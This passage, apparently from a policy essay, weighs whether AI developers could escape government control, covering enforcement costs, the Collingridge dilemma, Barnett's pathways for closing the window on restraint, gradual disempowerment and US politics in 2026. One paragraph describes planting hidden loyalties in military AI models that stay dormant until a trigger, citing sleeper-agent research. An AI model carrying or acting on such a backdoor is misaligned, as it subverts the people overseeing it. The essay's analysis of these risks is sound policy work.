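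Robots would matter most, because they could replace the guards, engineers and soldiers whose consent a company now needs. They are still far from doing so. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. To become stronger than the state, a US company would need a force that could rival the US armed forces, which have about 1.3 million people on active duty. Even the East India Company took generations to build its army. A developer assembling a robot army in Texas would also have to hide its factories from the state government, the electricity company and its neighbours.

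Subverting weapons that the state had already bought would be easier, and this possibility worries Cotra as well as Davidson and colleagues. A developer may lose access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, as Anthropic did with Claude, but a hidden loyalty would not depend on access. It would be built into the model before installation and stay hidden until a signal triggered it, as the year 2024 triggered Hubinger's models. The armed forces can reduce this danger by inspecting models closely, using several suppliers to check on each other, and keeping people who can refuse an order in the chain of command. Keeping people in the chain gets harder as weapons become faster and more automated.

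### Making enforcement too costly

A company can escape the state's control without defeating an army by making an order more difficult or damaging to enforce than officials are willing to accept.

Criminals have forced a state to back down without being stronger than it. In October 2019 Mexican soldiers captured Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, in the city of Culiacán. Hundreds of gunmen from his cartel blocked the roads, burned vehicles and took soldiers hostage. Within hours the government let him go, and President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said that capturing one criminal was not worth people's lives. The cartel could never have beaten the Mexican army in a war, but it had made Guzmán very dangerous to arrest. In January 2023 the government accepted that danger and sent the army back. The army captured Guzmán in fighting that killed 29 people, and Mexico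 extradited him to the United States that September.

Uber used its popularity, rather than force, to get its way in Portland, Oregon. In December 2014 it began operating there without the city's permission. It used a software tool called Greyball to identify city inspectors and show them cars that did not exist, so they could not catch its drivers. Portland sued, Uber agreed to pause, and within months the city had legalised the service. This is close to defiance, since Uber broke the rules and officials then changed them. But Uber faced only a few inspectors enforcing taxi regulations that many residents disliked. A national government that believed a model could help someone build a weapon would tolerate far more expense and unpopularity to enforce its rules.

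Without making any threat, an AI company could make it harder for a state to enforce the law against it by getting the state and its citizens to depend on its products. It could also threaten damage, such as using its models to attack the power grid. But that would turn a regulatory dispute into a crime and give officials a reason to accept enormous losses to stop the company. The police could arrest the executives who made the threat unless they fled to a friendly country, and then they would need that country's protection.

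Wealth may also help a company disobey the law by making fixed fines trivial. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A company with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in that much in less than eight minutes, and might reasonably treat the fine as a fee for breaking the rule. Governments can deal with this by tying fines to revenue, as the EU does. They can also order a company to withdraw a model, as the Commerce Department did in June, so that it can't keep offering the model by paying a fine.

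## Does gradual AI progress favour governments or companies?

A company could most easily outgrow its host state if AI improved so fast that a lead of a few months became decisive. In a gradual takeoff, AI improves over years, and no single leap gives one actor a decisive lead. Power could still shift slowly between governments and companies, and it is not obvious which would benefit.

Gradual progress gives governments time to respond. Early accidents involve weaker systems, so they can alarm officials before AI can do enormous damage. Voters can replace legislators who ignored the warnings, and agencies can hire testers and learn from their mistakes.

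Companies can use the same years to make themselves indispensable. If a ministry hands another 5 per cent of its work to one supplier's AI each year, that supplier's models will do three-quarters of the work after 15 years, and the ministry will be locked in. No single year's change will have seemed worth opposing, so officials waiting for an obvious moment to intervene will have missed their chance.

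### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Both are rarely true at once, because nobody knows what a technology will do while it is new and easy to change. By the time people discover the harm, the technology is often "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that it is extremely difficult to control (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The pacing problem the Collingridge dilemma technological determinism*, 2018).

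One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Cars were still few enough for a government to restrict them easily. By the time smog and traffic deaths were obvious, people had built suburbs that were hard to live in without a car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and organise social and economic life around it. Wide use therefore reveals the harm while making the technology harder to give up.

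The dilemma often holds, but not always. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans worldwide, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and have since almost ended it. They succeeded largely because manufacturers could develop substitutes, so people could keep using refrigerators.

AI also differs from the motor car because its makers warned early that it could be dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. But officials can't work out from such a general warning which model to stop or what to require of its developer.

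Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer choices that would be easy to reverse if they turned out to be wrong. For a government buying AI, this could mean paying for a second supplier long before it had any complaint about the first.

### A race between two rates

Whether time helps a government depends on how fast two quantities grow. Let K be the harm to the country from restraining AI companies, for example by halting their newest models for six months. K rises as more people rely on AI. Let C be the greatest such harm the government could impose without backing down. C is a rough measure of state capacity, and it rises as officials gain expertise, legal powers and experience. The government can restrain the companies as long as C is larger than K.

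If K grows by a factor of k each year and C by a smaller factor c, the number of years until restraint is out of reach is

t = ln(C / K) / ln(k / c)

where C and K are the starting values. If c is at least as large as k, that day never comes. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the government can at first bear four times the cost of restraint.

| Invented case | Yearly growth in the cost of restraint | Yearly growth in state capacity | Years until restraint is out of reach |
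|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 per cent | 5 per cent | 10.4 |
| Medium | 60 per cent | 70 per cent | Never |
| Fast | 200 per cent | 100 per cent | 3.4 |

The outcome depends on how well the government prepares as well as how fast AI progresses. The government keeps control in the medium case and loses it in the slow and fast cases. In the slow case, AI spreads too quietly to frighten anyone, so officials do little to prepare. In the medium case, a few bad accidents might persuade legislators to fund inspectors and give them powers. If officials prepared as little in the medium case as in the slow one, the government would lose the ability to restrain AI companies after 3.3 years, slightly sooner than in the fast case.

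A single good decision helps more when AI progress is slow. A law that doubled the government's capacity overnight would give it 5.2 extra years in the slow case but only 1.7 in the fast one.

Real capacity grows in jumps, and the two rates affect each other. Companies that grow rich as AI spreads can lobby against the laws that would raise C, while an accident caused by widely used AI can make those laws easier to pass. Nobody has measured either rate. One discouraging sign is that Congress kept CAISI's budget flat for three years while Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly.

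### What could close the window

In "The Closing Window" (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks for developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Under the demanding restrictions he has in mind, governments would ban training above a set amount of computing, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict some research. They would also let other countries check that they had done so. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

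He describes 15 pathways by which governments could lose this option and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | What could go wrong | Barnett's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing or new chips, or somebody defeats the monitoring | Two difficult to reverse, one reversible |
| Training limits | Developers train on many small clusters, need less computing or find a new approach, or the research restrictions fail | Two almost impossible to reverse, two difficult |
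| Dangerous models | Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases a model that can operate without people | All three almost impossible to reverse |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, nobody punishes violations, or geopolitics changes | Two difficult to reverse, three reversible |

Barnett rates company influence as reversible and social dependence as hard to reverse. This seems plausible, because one election can remove a company's allies from office, whereas a hospital that has stopped training people to do a job may need years to start again. He also thinks company influence would make governments less willing to accept the foreign inspections his plan requires.

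Some of the pathways would close the window even if companies had no political influence. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After five years at the slowest rate, it would take about 400 chips. After only two years at the fastest rate, it would take about 28, and inspectors would have to search for clusters that fit in an ordinary office.

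He also argues that nobody can see a clear point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, exactly what it will be able to do, so governments might learn only afterwards that they had waited too long. He therefore wants them to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents. These steps fit Collingridge's advice fairly well, because they would not halt AI development and several would give officials information they lack.

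The ratings are Barnett's own classifications, not measurements, and another researcher could reasonably sort the pathways differently. He doesn't estimate how long any reversal would take or what it would cost. He has also co-written a paper on how to halt dangerous AI work, so he isn't neutral about restraint. More importantly, a government that wanted milder regulation could lose many of these options and still have control. For example, it could fine a company for hiding an accident without finding every chip in the world. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful for regulation based mainly on liability or reporting.

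### When the state needs its citizens less

Gradual progress could also harm citizens without either side defeating the other. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator has to avoid enraging the population, because his soldiers come from it and can refuse to shoot.

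If AI took over most of this work, people would lose that protection even if they could still vote. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insisted on human staff would lose business to competitors, and a country that kept humans in charge of its defence might fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state could easily fix this. If it taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people might live comfortably, but they would depend on a government that needed very little from them.

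In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less financial reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, because it can prosper without their work. Drago and Laine expect the same of governments that live on taxes from AI companies. As a warning sign, they suggest watching where a state's revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

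Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource wealth doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes welfare spending in Oman and other Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt, and they expect AI surveillance and drones to reduce that fear. Norway did well because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil.

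Another reason for doubt is that politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions because retired people vote, even though most of them no longer work. Citizens without jobs might protect themselves in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a state that no longer needed its citizens could weaken their voting rights without much harm to itself. This is untested, because pensioners have always lived in countries that needed other people to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

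Both accounts mainly describe citizens losing power to companies and states together. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, companies gain influence over governments as their growing wealth helps them shape policy. But governments also gain power over their citizens, and companies and governments may both hand more and more decisions to AI that neither fully controls.

The oil comparison suggests that ownership decides whether AI progress favours governments or companies. Saudi Arabia owns its oil company, so oil revenue strengthens the state. If private AI developers earned most of a country's income, they would have structural power over the government, while the government had power over everyone else. Public ownership could remove the companies' advantage, but it would not make the government more dependent on its citizens. It might make the resource curse worse, because the government would no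 longer have to bargain with anyone for its revenue.

### How quickly politicians responded in 2026

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, about a tenth of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $70 billion a year. Four months later the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

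The bill might not have covered the accident that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Quick legislation can easily fail to cover the problems it is meant to address when officials know so little about what happens inside the companies.

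The rest of Congress was slower. Some House Democrats wanted to delay a September recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance of action before the elections was almost gone. By the end of the month, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled.

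Officials with existing powers had moved much faster in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to take two models offline and the company complied the same day. But those officials answer to President Trump, who says he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The executive branch can therefore act fastest, but it is also the branch least inclined to slow the industry down.

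Some of the pressure to slow down came from the companies. In July, AI company staff wrote a letter about the pace of development. In September, Amodei asked developers to coordinate on the speed of progress and governments to cooperate in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. WPXI notes that it remained unclear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice.

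These calls suggest that no developer feels able to slow down much alone, because competitors would overtake it. The companies may need a government to hold all of them to the same limit, which would give officials some leverage. But if companies only promise to slow down, they choose when to do it and can break the promise when a rival gets ahead.

A slower pace would help a government only if it used the extra time. In the example above, suppose state capacity grows by 5 per cent a year. Slowing the growth in the cost of restraint from 60 to 20 per cent a year would postpone the loss of control from 3.3 years to 10.4, but would not prevent it. The campaign group Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all frontier development, argues that a pause would let Congress write better laws, but a pause would also reduce the urgency that leads Congress to legislate.

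In a September poll cited by WPXI, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and can then compel executives to testify and hand over documents. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Subpoenas would make such requests much harder to ignore, even if Congress passed no new law.

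Passing laws will be harder. Democrats have 56 seats in the Senate, so they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Democrats also disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a single panel on AI because it would reduce their committees' authority.

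Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill Congress must pass every year, such as the one authorising defence spending. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Passing rules that way would repeat the pattern of officials acting only after serious harm. If no crisis comes and Trump vetoes every bill, the next good opportunity may be a new president in January 2029, two and a half years after the Hugging Face break-in. In the invented fast case, that delay would take up nearly three-quarters of the available time.

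US states may act sooner than the federal government. Lau and colleagues report that in November Democrats took full control of six more state governments and gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30 governorships. A state can require developers to report accidents and pay for harm, but it cannot control chip exports or negotiate inspections with China.
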